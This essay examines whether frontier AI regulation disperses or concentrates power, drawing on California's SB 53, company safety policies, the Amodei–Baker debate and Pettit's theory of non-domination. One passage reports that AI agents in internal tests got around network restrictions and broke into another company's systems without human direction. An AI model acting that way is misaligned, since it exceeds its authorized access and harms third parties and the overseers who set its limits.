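# Frontier AI regulation as a democratic check on powerful AI companies

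## Who decides about catastrophic AI risk today

Frontier AI regulation consists of existing and proposed laws governing the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of the debate is about whether such laws would prevent accidents and misuse, but it is also political. A few companies now decide, largely on their own authority, what dangers their systems may impose on everyone else. Supporters of regulation want to bring those decisions under public control. Opponents fear that a government able to overrule the companies would hold more dangerous power than the companies do now.

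### Frontier developers

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators have used computing power as a stand-in. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ elementary calculations, according to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53* (2025). That total includes the first training run and any later adjustments to the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face stricter requirements.

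In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Angelo (2026) writes that "a handful of AI labs" in the United States and China dominate the field. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Universities have largely stopped building leading models. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) recounts that the techniques behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded research, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked.

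The companies have grown very fast. Anthropic, founded in 2021, went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Such valuations swing widely. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the company above $2 trillion for part of the same day. OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares, was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in early November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gave a valuation of $730 billion, not counting the money it was then raising.

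OpenAI said it had passed one billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December it reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The true number of people may be lower because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, a weakness that Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traces to OpenAI's own study.

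Some leaders of these companies find their position uncomfortable. Angelo reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident".

### Catastrophic risk

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of mass death or comparably vast damage, for example through AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. Very few people know how to design a new pathogen, and that scarcity protects everyone else from biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a model that could replace those experts, allowing a well-funded team to produce a biological agent as harmful as COVID-19, or worse, without recruiting any of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. Such an outbreak could kill people who had never used the model or heard of the company that trained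 it.

Lawmakers and AI companies choose how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophic risk. The California law covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. An earlier draft required more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The enacted definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Anthropic uses the term for something far larger, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so an incident that killed a thousand people would exceed California's death threshold but might fall well short of Anthropic's definition. Anthropic addresses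 the statutory meaning in separate documents.

### What the companies decide

A developer first decides how large a model to train, what abilities it should have, and whether to continue if early tests look worrying. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that set out whether it believes a model's benefits to the world justify the risks of training or releasing it, so one company weighs the gains and losses for the whole world.

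The developer also chooses which dangers to look for. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the main companies track three: cyberattack, biological weapons, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up every other danger. One company writes in its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that it concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". That may be a sensible use of limited staff, but it also means that a danger the company considers theoretical may go unexamined, however seriously other people take it.

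The next step is to judge whether a test result is acceptable. Engineers in older industries do this by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. The company both writes the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if the company determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

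Many developers also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. The choice can determine whether a model is judged dangerous. If a rival already sells a model that gives attackers substantial help, a second such model adds little danger, even though it would be plainly dangerous compared with a world that had neither. If every company uses its rivals' models as the baseline, total risk can rise while each release looks harmless. As an internal safeguard, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in its governance structure, to approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

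The decision to release a model also stays inside the company. At OpenAI, top management makes that decision. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, oversees the safety policy under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The group reviews the evidence and advises management on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

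Last, the company decides whom to tell, and how much. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before the announcement, after several days of tests. It tightened security around the model, extended automatic monitoring to all the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new standard. It said it would work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" on further testing.

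OpenAI acted quickly and told the public within a day, which is faster than many industries disclose bad news. But the company had written the definition, run the tests and interpreted the results, and it then chose the precautions and the outside bodies that would take part. If it had interpreted the same results more leniently, few outsiders could have objected.

### Voluntary policies and legal duties

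A *voluntary safety policy* is a promise that the company making it can rewrite. OpenAI had said it would release no model posing more than a "medium" risk, but it revised its policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a competitor had already released something similar. Anthropic calls its own policy a "voluntary framework" and issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

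Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The worry is reasonable, but it supports common rules at least as well as it supports company discretion. Anthropic itself concludes that outside bodies should probably judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

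Promises made at international meetings have the same limits. Under the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the leading companies agreed to state the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, but each company sets its own level.

A *legal duty* binds a company until a public body changes it, and breaking it can bring a penalty. In practice, legal duties and voluntary commitments overlap. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its framework also breaks state law. But developers write the framework themselves, and they can set and amend its thresholds, provided they publish any change and the reason for it within 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, while a separate, older voluntary policy remains the foundation for its practices,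 including those that go beyond the law.

Legal duties also differ in who creates them and who can undo them. A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone within its scope until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An *agency rule*, or regulation, is a binding requirement that a government body writes under powers a statute gives it. Agencies can revise their rules without a new vote in the legislature, which helps rules keep up with fast-changing technology but gives officials more discretion. California's legislators had to choose between the two approaches in 2025, when a draft of SB 53 allowed the state's Attorney General to change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power after opponents objected, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. The Department of Technology now sends the legislature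 recommendations each year, and only the legislature can act on them.

An *executive order* is an instruction from a president or governor to the executive branch. It needs no vote, it directs agencies more than private companies, and a successor can revoke it in a day. President Biden used one to get around deadlock in Congress over AI, and President Trump rolled it back soon after returning to office, as *Silicon Sovereigns* notes.

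A *contract* binds only those who sign it. When a government buys AI services, it and the seller can each set conditions, and either can walk away from terms it dislikes. In a *lawsuit*, a court applies existing law to a particular dispute, usually after the harm has occurred. People with a legal claim can sue without waiting for a regulator, but they need lawyers who can match the company's. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes even the state's lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" in competition and copyright disputes with technology companies.

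### Public control

The case for regulation relies mainly on three instruments. A *disclosure duty* legally requires a company to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents. In an *external audit*, a body that the company does not control examines the company's safety claims. *Tort liability* is the duty, enforced by private lawsuit, to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others. Each could serve as a *check*, a way for one body to find out about, question, change or stop another body's decision.

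Most of the relevant law comes from three places. The US federal government can pass laws for the whole country and override state laws on the same matter, which is called *pre-emption*. US states can act where Congress has not, as California did with its disclosure law. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the European market, wherever they are based.

Some executives want governments to go further. In June 2026 Amodei proposed giving the state the power to "block or deter deployment" of models it considers too dangerous. The New Republic answered that the heads of AI companies have a financial interest in whatever rules preserve their business. *Silicon Sovereigns* argues that AI is moving economic and political power away from governments and towards companies. Public control would move some of it back. But even if every executive were sincere, an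 office that can halt the main product of a trillion-dollar company can also favour one company over another, or punish one that has displeased the government of the day. It is therefore unclear whether public control would disperse power by giving more people a say in these decisions, or concentrate it in the hands of whoever controls the regulator.

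## The argument that regulation disperses power, premise by premise

The fear that regulation would concentrate power is older than most of the laws now in dispute. In 2023, a white paper on frontier AI, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards and licences for companies developing the most capable models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) replied that these measures could do more damage than the dangers they aimed to prevent.

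Howard argued that a leading model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the company's own staff keep the full version. If AI becomes very powerful, those staff will too, and people who want that power will try to steal the model, join the company, or join the government department that controls access. Licensing would add an "undemocratic licensing board" with the final say over who may build such models, and Howard thought this board might become the most powerful group in the world. He supported other kinds of regulation, such as liability for harmful uses of AI and a duty to disclose when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure.

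The investor Gavin Baker revived the charge on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026. He said people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", and the remark remains hearsay, but Baker's wider argument does not depend on it. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Baker sees only two ways to handle dangerous AI. Society can either leave it to a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread it as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to centralise. Baker prefers to spread it, since trusting absolute power to be kind has rarely worked. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI czar,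 agreed that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

### The reply

In a post on X on 15 August 2026, Amodei called Baker's two options a "false choice". He wrote that people who equate regulation with concentrated power underrate how far fair procedures can decentralise it. Courts can seem stuffy and elitist, he argued, but they defend vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. "At their best," he wrote, "institutions can vest power in ideas rather than people". He also argued that AI would not stay dispersed if governments left it alone, because the best models need so much computing power. Developers can publish a model's *open weights*, the numerical values that let anyone with suitable hardware run it. Amodei argued that this mostly moves power towards whoever owns the most chips.

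Spelled out, the reply has five steps:

1. AI companies impose catastrophic risks on people who did not consent to them.
2. Those people cannot hold the companies to account.
3. Regulation makes the companies' decisions answerable to public institutions.
4. Public institutions are more accountable to those people than the companies are.
5. Concentrated power therefore falls overall.

Few supporters defend every premise. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June 2026, mainly argues that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". OpenAI asks Congress to require public safety frameworks, yearly outside audits, incident reports, and a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The law would pre-empt state laws on the same risks.

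Both companies have a stake in the argument. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, noted that both were heading for stock market listings in August. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors, according to Fortune. The computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, observe that the companies know best what their models can do, but could also use safety arguments to win rules that limit competition. They conclude that taking the companies' policy advice at face value would be naive.

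Some people without a company to protect make much the same case. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, asks who should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish: "CEOs of companies or democratically chosen governments?" He writes that the answer should be obvious to anyone who believes in democracy. The youth group Encode Justice went further in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint statement with the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which supported federal licences with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

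Bengio is more cautious about licences, and warned in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that licensing and limits on open-source release could themselves concentrate power. If only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories could become dangerously powerful. This is close to Howard's fear, but Bengio thinks better governance can contain the danger. He would require companies to open their boards to civil society, independent scientists and international representatives, and to give trusted researchers controlled access to their models.

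### Risk without consent

Bengio describes AI risk as an *externality*, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction that creates it. A company that releases a model a month early earns an extra month of revenue, but if the model then helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed. According to *The Right to AI* (2025), under democratic theories the public should have input into decisions that affect it.

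An obvious objection is that no modern society asks everyone to consent to every risk. Cars and chemical plants endanger bystanders who never agreed to them, and most of those bystanders also benefit from transport and medicine. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered a defence of this kind. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's agency.

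Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This answers the comparison with cars fairly well, because legislatures and public agencies decide how dangerous a car may be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes AI technologists for trying to set the tolerable level of risk themselves. The premise is therefore most convincing if it requires only that someone answerable to the public has accepted the risk on people's behalf, not that each person has agreed to it.

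Polls suggest that many Americans would not accept it on the present terms. In one that Austin cites, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. However, respondents had to give up nothing to answer this way, and the polls do not show how much medical progress or income anyone would give up for more safety.

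Howard had a different objection. He argued that the law should regulate the use of models, not their development, because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. Events have weakened this argument. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that no human directed the individual steps. A check that begins only when a product goes on sale would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

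A company may expose people to a risk that it has judged well and that never materialises. Whether this wrongs them is a harder question, and the answer depends on whether *domination*, being subject to power that one cannot control, is bad in itself.

### Accountability without regulation

Opponents can fairly point out that AI companies already answer to customers, investors, employees and courts. Customers do have some influence. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system, then reversed course after researchers objected, as Konwinski recounts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. But those researchers were unusually well placed to notice the problem. Someone whose local power station is vulnerable to a new model may not use the model at all, and so may have no influence as a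 customer.

Investors have been less demanding. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic warned in its listing documents that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and still went public at an enormous valuation. Shareholders would lose money if a disaster ruined the company, but no more than they had invested, however many people the disaster harmed.

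Employees see more of an AI company's work than anyone outside it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). His resignation helped start a public argument but gave nobody the authority to stop a project. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that outside evaluators can likewise investigate and warn but cannot stop a release. They define control as requiring someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome.

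Courts can also make a company pay damages, which a resignation or a bad review cannot do. How far they already hold companies to account depends on whether victims can prove who caused the harm and whether a company could pay for a catastrophe. If liability works well, the case for a new regulator is weaker.

### Bringing decisions under public institutions

A law described as democratic can still leave the important decisions with AI companies. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend precautions but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

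Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on the blueprint, points out that the requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. This is a serious weakness because CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year. Kornbluh notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, by comparison, spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs.

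Khan also warns that if Congress abolished the state laws first, California's working law could disappear years before its federal replacement functioned. Congress could abolish those laws with a single vote, but experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers both rely on the term. Khan still considers the blueprint among the first comprehensive frameworks that a frontier developer has put before policymakers, and thinks its disclosure rules are ready to build now.

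More disclosure would not satisfy everyone. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes transparency from democratic authorisation, since a company can fully explain choices that nobody gave it the right to make. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that officials cannot judge a technology that only the companies understand, so they will depend on the companies' experts even when the law puts officials in charge. Whether regulation makes decisions answerable to the public thus depends on what disclosure, audits and liability let outsiders learn and do, and on whether the companies end up shaping the rules.

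### Are public institutions more accountable?

The simplest reason to prefer public institutions is that voters can remove a president or a legislator but not Altman or Amodei. This reason is weaker for people in other countries, who may bear the same risks but cannot vote in American elections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that national AI projects have a legitimacy problem much like the companies' own, since one country would be making decisions for all of humanity.

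Recent American experience gives opponents better evidence. The White House persuaded leading AI companies to sign a voluntary safety accord on 29 September 2026. In the weeks before, Trump had threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. Austin argues that the accord leaves the administration free to approve cooperation it likes and use competition law against cooperation it dislikes. If the polls are right, officials were using government power to push companies away from what most of the public wanted.

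That episode shows how officials behave when they have wide discretion and few legal duties, so it counts most against regulation that gives them that much freedom. Kornbluh would have Congress write specific duties and firm deadlines into statute, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a missed deadline would instead free the company to release its model, so the company would benefit when the agency is slow or short of money.

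Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, trust neither companies nor national governments to set the pace of AI development, and propose a citizens' assembly independent of both. The underlying disagreement is whether winning an election is enough to make officials' check on companies democratic, or whether the officials must also follow published rules that others can enforce against them.

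### Transfer, conditions and spread

Even if every earlier premise holds, it does not follow that regulation disperses power. Suppose five companies each decide whether to release their own models, and Congress hands all five decisions to one elected official. The decisions are now more accountable, because voters can remove the official, but also more concentrated, because one person makes them all. Supporters need a further premise about how regulation divides authority, and "public control" can mean several different things.

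A government can *transfer* a decision to itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its powers over sensitive exports to require a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 for all users worldwide, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. One department had, in effect, decided who could use a product in every country. The restriction was temporary, but Kahn reports that it helped prompt the British government to study the consequences of losing access to American models.

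A government can instead *attach conditions* to a decision that the company still makes. OpenAI's blueprint mostly does this, requiring the developer to test, publish and submit to audits. The developer remains responsible for the release afterwards. These conditions give the state little new power, but they also barely reduce the company's power if they are weak.

A law can also spread a decision among several bodies. Kornbluh surveys proposals under which testers assigned by the government would check a model, state attorneys general and private citizens could sue over violations, and developers would be liable for foreseeable injuries. This keeps any single body from controlling the outcome only if the bodies are independent of one another. Kornbluh warns that the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, so several federal agencies may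 all be under the president's control.

The two sides also mean different things by power. Baker and Howard want more people to have the models, while Amodei is mainly concerned with who decides what risks the models may impose. A law could spread power over those decisions while narrowing access to the models, for example by involving many public bodies in each release but making releases so expensive that only three companies attempt them. Konwinski, who takes the dangers seriously, would widen access through a well-funded public research commons with enough computing power to work near the frontier. Whether regulation reduces concentration overall therefore depends partly on how it affects competition, and on whether the companies and their regulators stay separate.

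### One dangerous model, four arrangements

Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing a new model when its testers find that the model can guide an attacker of ordinary skill through a break-in at the control centre of a regional electricity grid. A filter stops most such requests, but a patient user can get around it. A rival plans to launch a similar model next month. The company could release the model with the filter, offer it only to vetted customers, or wait. OpenAI faced a similar choice with Astra.

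If the company acts alone, its chief executive decides on the advice of colleagues, and the grid operator hears about the danger only if the company chooses to tell it. September's White House accord would change little. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and provides no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

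If the company must publish its test results before release, the chief executive still decides, but the grid operator can prepare and legislators can object. But a full account of the break-in would help attackers, so the company has a good reason to withhold the facts that outsiders need to judge its decision. Khan suggests filing an unredacted version with a regulator, who can check whether the company has hidden too much.

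How much a mandatory audit constrains a company depends largely on who wrote the test. If the auditor checks the company against its own safety framework, and that framework accepts a filter that stops most attacks, the auditor has to approve the release. The company has already decided how much risk to the grid is acceptable, and the auditor judges only compliance. Under a public standard, whoever wrote the standard would make that decision. The auditor's refusal also has to be enforceable, whether through law or, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, through a contract that gives an outsider authority to stop the release.

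If an agency *can block* the model, an official can keep it off the market even when the chief executive wants to sell it. As long as the company is also free to hold the model back, a release needs the agreement of both, so neither controls it alone. But the agency has power over every company's models, and it could block this one while approving the rival's. And if officials can punish a company for slowing down, as Trump threatened to do, the government can force a release as well as forbid one.

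## Non-domination: why a well-meaning company is not enough

A company that exposes people to a risk that never materialises may still wrong them, depending partly on what freedom is. *Republicanism*, a view in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, holds that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them, however kindly the powerful behave. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the modern theory in *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), drawing on the historian Quentin Skinner's work on Roman and early modern ideas of liberty. If Pettit is right, even a careful AI company or a well-meaning regulator can leave people less free by holding unchecked power over them.

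### The kindly master

The main rival view is *freedom as non-interference*, which Isaiah Berlin discussed in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". It holds that people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs their choices. Republicans object that, on this view, a slave has a good deal of freedom if his kind master has a legal right to whip him but almost never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that the slave even becomes freer over time if he learns to read his master's moods and stays in favour, because the master interferes less and less, although he could still whip him tomorrow. Frederick Douglass, a former slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

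Berlin compared a free choice to a row of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that people are still unfree if a doorkeeper can close any of the doors at will. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives a modern example, in which an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets him speak freely at election time, so he speaks only with the employer's permission.

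The two views also lead to different judgements about law. If freedom is non-interference, every law reduces it, even when the law is worth having. On Pettit's view, a law does not dominate people who share control over it, and a law that limits a master's power makes his subjects freer. Critics who make the common complaint that AI regulation trades freedom for safety are therefore assuming that Berlin's view is correct. But non-interference surely has some value of its own, so a fair procedure does not justify a pointless rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, few people would want to live in a community that regulated every detail of their lives, even through impeccable procedures.

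### What makes power arbitrary

In Pettit's account, one agent *interferes* with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. Adding a penalty counts as replacement, because speaking freely is a different option from speaking freely and losing one's job for it. An agent *dominates* someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes Pettit's 1996 version, in which the dominating party can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain choices that the other person is in a position to make.

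*Arbitrary* power, in this sense, is unchecked power. It can be predictable, because a slave who can predict his master's behaviour is still a slave. It also need not be unjust. Otherwise, people would need to agree on what justice requires before they could tell who was free.

Pettit has changed how he describes the check that would make power safe. In his 2003 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Republicanism*, a state does not dominate its citizens if something forces it to track the interests they openly share. Since *On the People's Terms*, he has preferred to call dominating power *uncontrolled*, meaning that the people subject to it do not control it. The encyclopedia's current entry describes this as clearer wording for the same idea. The change makes little difference for AI companies. A company that serves the public's interests voluntarily would fail both versions of the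 test, since even the earlier one required something to force the powerful to behave well.

Even firm interference leaves a person free if that person controls it in the right way. In an example from Pettit's 2012 book, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep her from drinking tonight, but he does so on her instructions.

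The political theorist Frank Lovett understands control differently. He thinks power stops being arbitrary when it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. A strict AI safety standard written by industry experts and impartially enforced by courts might satisfy him. Pettit would also want to know whether the people exposed to the risk had any control over the standard.

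Not all domination is serious enough to make someone an unfree person. Pettit is mainly concerned with the *basic liberties*, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating, moving and changing jobs. People have enough protection when they pass his *eyeball test*, which means they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to their power to interfere. The test does not require complete safety, and Pettit accepts that social norms or the prospect of disgrace can sometimes restrain powerful people well enough without a law.

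### Dominium and imperium

Republicans call domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. Husbands, employers and corporations can all hold such private power. Pettit would limit it with criminal and employment law, and with tort law, class actions and the right to form unions, which let people defend themselves. But a state strong enough to restrain a corporation is strong enough to dominate its own citizens. Republicans therefore condemn both and do not accept either as a cure for the other.

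Pettit describes three powers through which a state could dominate people. *Corralling* power would let it keep them inside its borders by force. *Discriminatory* power would let officials treat like cases differently. *Discretionary* power would let officials impose whatever general laws they liked, even if they applied them equally to everyone. He would remove these powers by guaranteeing a right to leave, establishing the rule of law with independent courts, and giving citizens an equal share in choosing and challenging the government.

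Pettit's *tough-luck test* assesses whether such arrangements are good enough. People who dislike a decision should have good reason to think that they were just unlucky, not that officials were hostile or indifferent to them. He gives the example of a government that builds a prison in someone's backyard. The neighbours may hate the decision, but the state has not dominated them if they had an equal share in controlling the procedure that produced it.

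A company can dominate people, but Pettit assumes that dominating a group matters only because of its effect on individuals. On this view, officials who bully an AI company wrong its staff and owners, and perhaps the users who depend on its models, but not the company itself.

### A careful company

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it instead to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, accepts that this may have been the responsible course. She objects that a private firm made such an important decision alone, without public deliberation or any structure to hold it accountable.

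Pettit's theory explains why a company's good judgement does not answer this objection. The public avoided the danger because Anthropic chose caution. If new managers or impatient shareholders had preferred an immediate launch, the public would have faced the danger with no more say in the decision. Domination comes in degrees. California's SB 53 reduces it slightly by making it easier for outsiders to object, but developers still write their own safety frameworks.

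Hamilton describes a smaller decision of the same kind at OpenAI. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access to stop the campaign. Many people would agree that a chatbot should not be mayor, but a private company had removed a potential candidate from a public election.

Companies sometimes try to bind themselves. Facebook set up an Oversight Board with the authority to reverse its decisions about users' posts. *Digital Domination* (Aytac, 2022) argued that such arrangements still depended on executives' goodwill. According to Stanger, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking in January 2025 and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. This is good evidence for Aytac's point, because the board had no say in these changes despite years of experience and more than $200 million in funding. OpenAI's Safety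 Advisory Group and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may restrain their companies more effectively, but neither answers to the public.

### A regulator with wide discretion

Pettit uses life-savers on a beach to illustrate the danger of official discretion. A local council hires them and gives them plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer getting cramp in deep water. They have no power to dominate anyone while they keep to those plans. But if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate everyone on the beach, however sensible their decisions were.

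A law that let an agency block any model it considered unsafe would give its officials power like that. Their freedom to favour one company over another would be discriminatory power in Pettit's sense. If they had to apply a published threshold, give reasons and defend their decision in court, a company whose model they blocked could find out whether they had treated its rival the same way.

American practice is far from this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which AI companies give the federal government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. The National Security Agency chooses the models through a classified process, and officials shared the detailed framework privately with a handful of companies. Stanger writes that the arrangement has "no exit" and "no appeal". "No exit" seems too strong for a voluntary scheme, but the secrecy is a problem on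 both Lovett's and Pettit's accounts, since people cannot challenge a decision made under rules they cannot read. Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* reports that the sociologist Alondra Nelson sees a "systematic preference for executive discretion over deliberative process" in the Trump administration's AI policy as a whole.

Some discretion is unavoidable, especially when new dangers appear faster than legislators can list them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the US Federal Reserve. Its officials have wide discretion, but they need not dominate anyone if they answer to a shared understanding of their goals and permitted methods. Pettit prefers appointed officials to elected ones for narrow tasks such as setting interest rates, because elections would tempt them to please particular groups. The theory therefore does not require AI regulators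 to stand for election or follow a checklist.

Non-domination requires *contestation*, an effective opportunity for citizens to challenge decisions. Officials must give reasons that outsiders can examine, and everyone must have an equal chance to object before an impartial body. A badly designed AI law might give that chance only to developers. A company could appeal against an order to delay its model, but people whose electricity supply the model endangered could not appeal against its approval. This would protect the company from domination by the state (imperium) and leave everyone else exposed to private domination (dominium). In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) sketch ways to build public challenges into AI governance, though they accept that suitable methods will vary from one system to another.

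People in other countries would still be in a weak position. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley wrote that a British parliament able to make the American colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last. The colonists had no vote in that parliament, so light taxes did not make them free. Users outside the United States were in a similar position in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's licence requirement led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide.

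### From social media to frontier AI

Most republican writing on technology companies concerns social media and search engines, and only some of it applies easily to catastrophic risk. Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind advertisements and social media feeds dominate people even when they do not actively interfere. He imagines a man shopping for an engagement ring who uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements might reveal the surprise to his partner. The man is dominated, in Hamilton's view, because he changes his behaviour to avoid a power he cannot control. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, and by Pettit's standard they are probably too low, because a spoiled surprise does not threaten a basic liberty.

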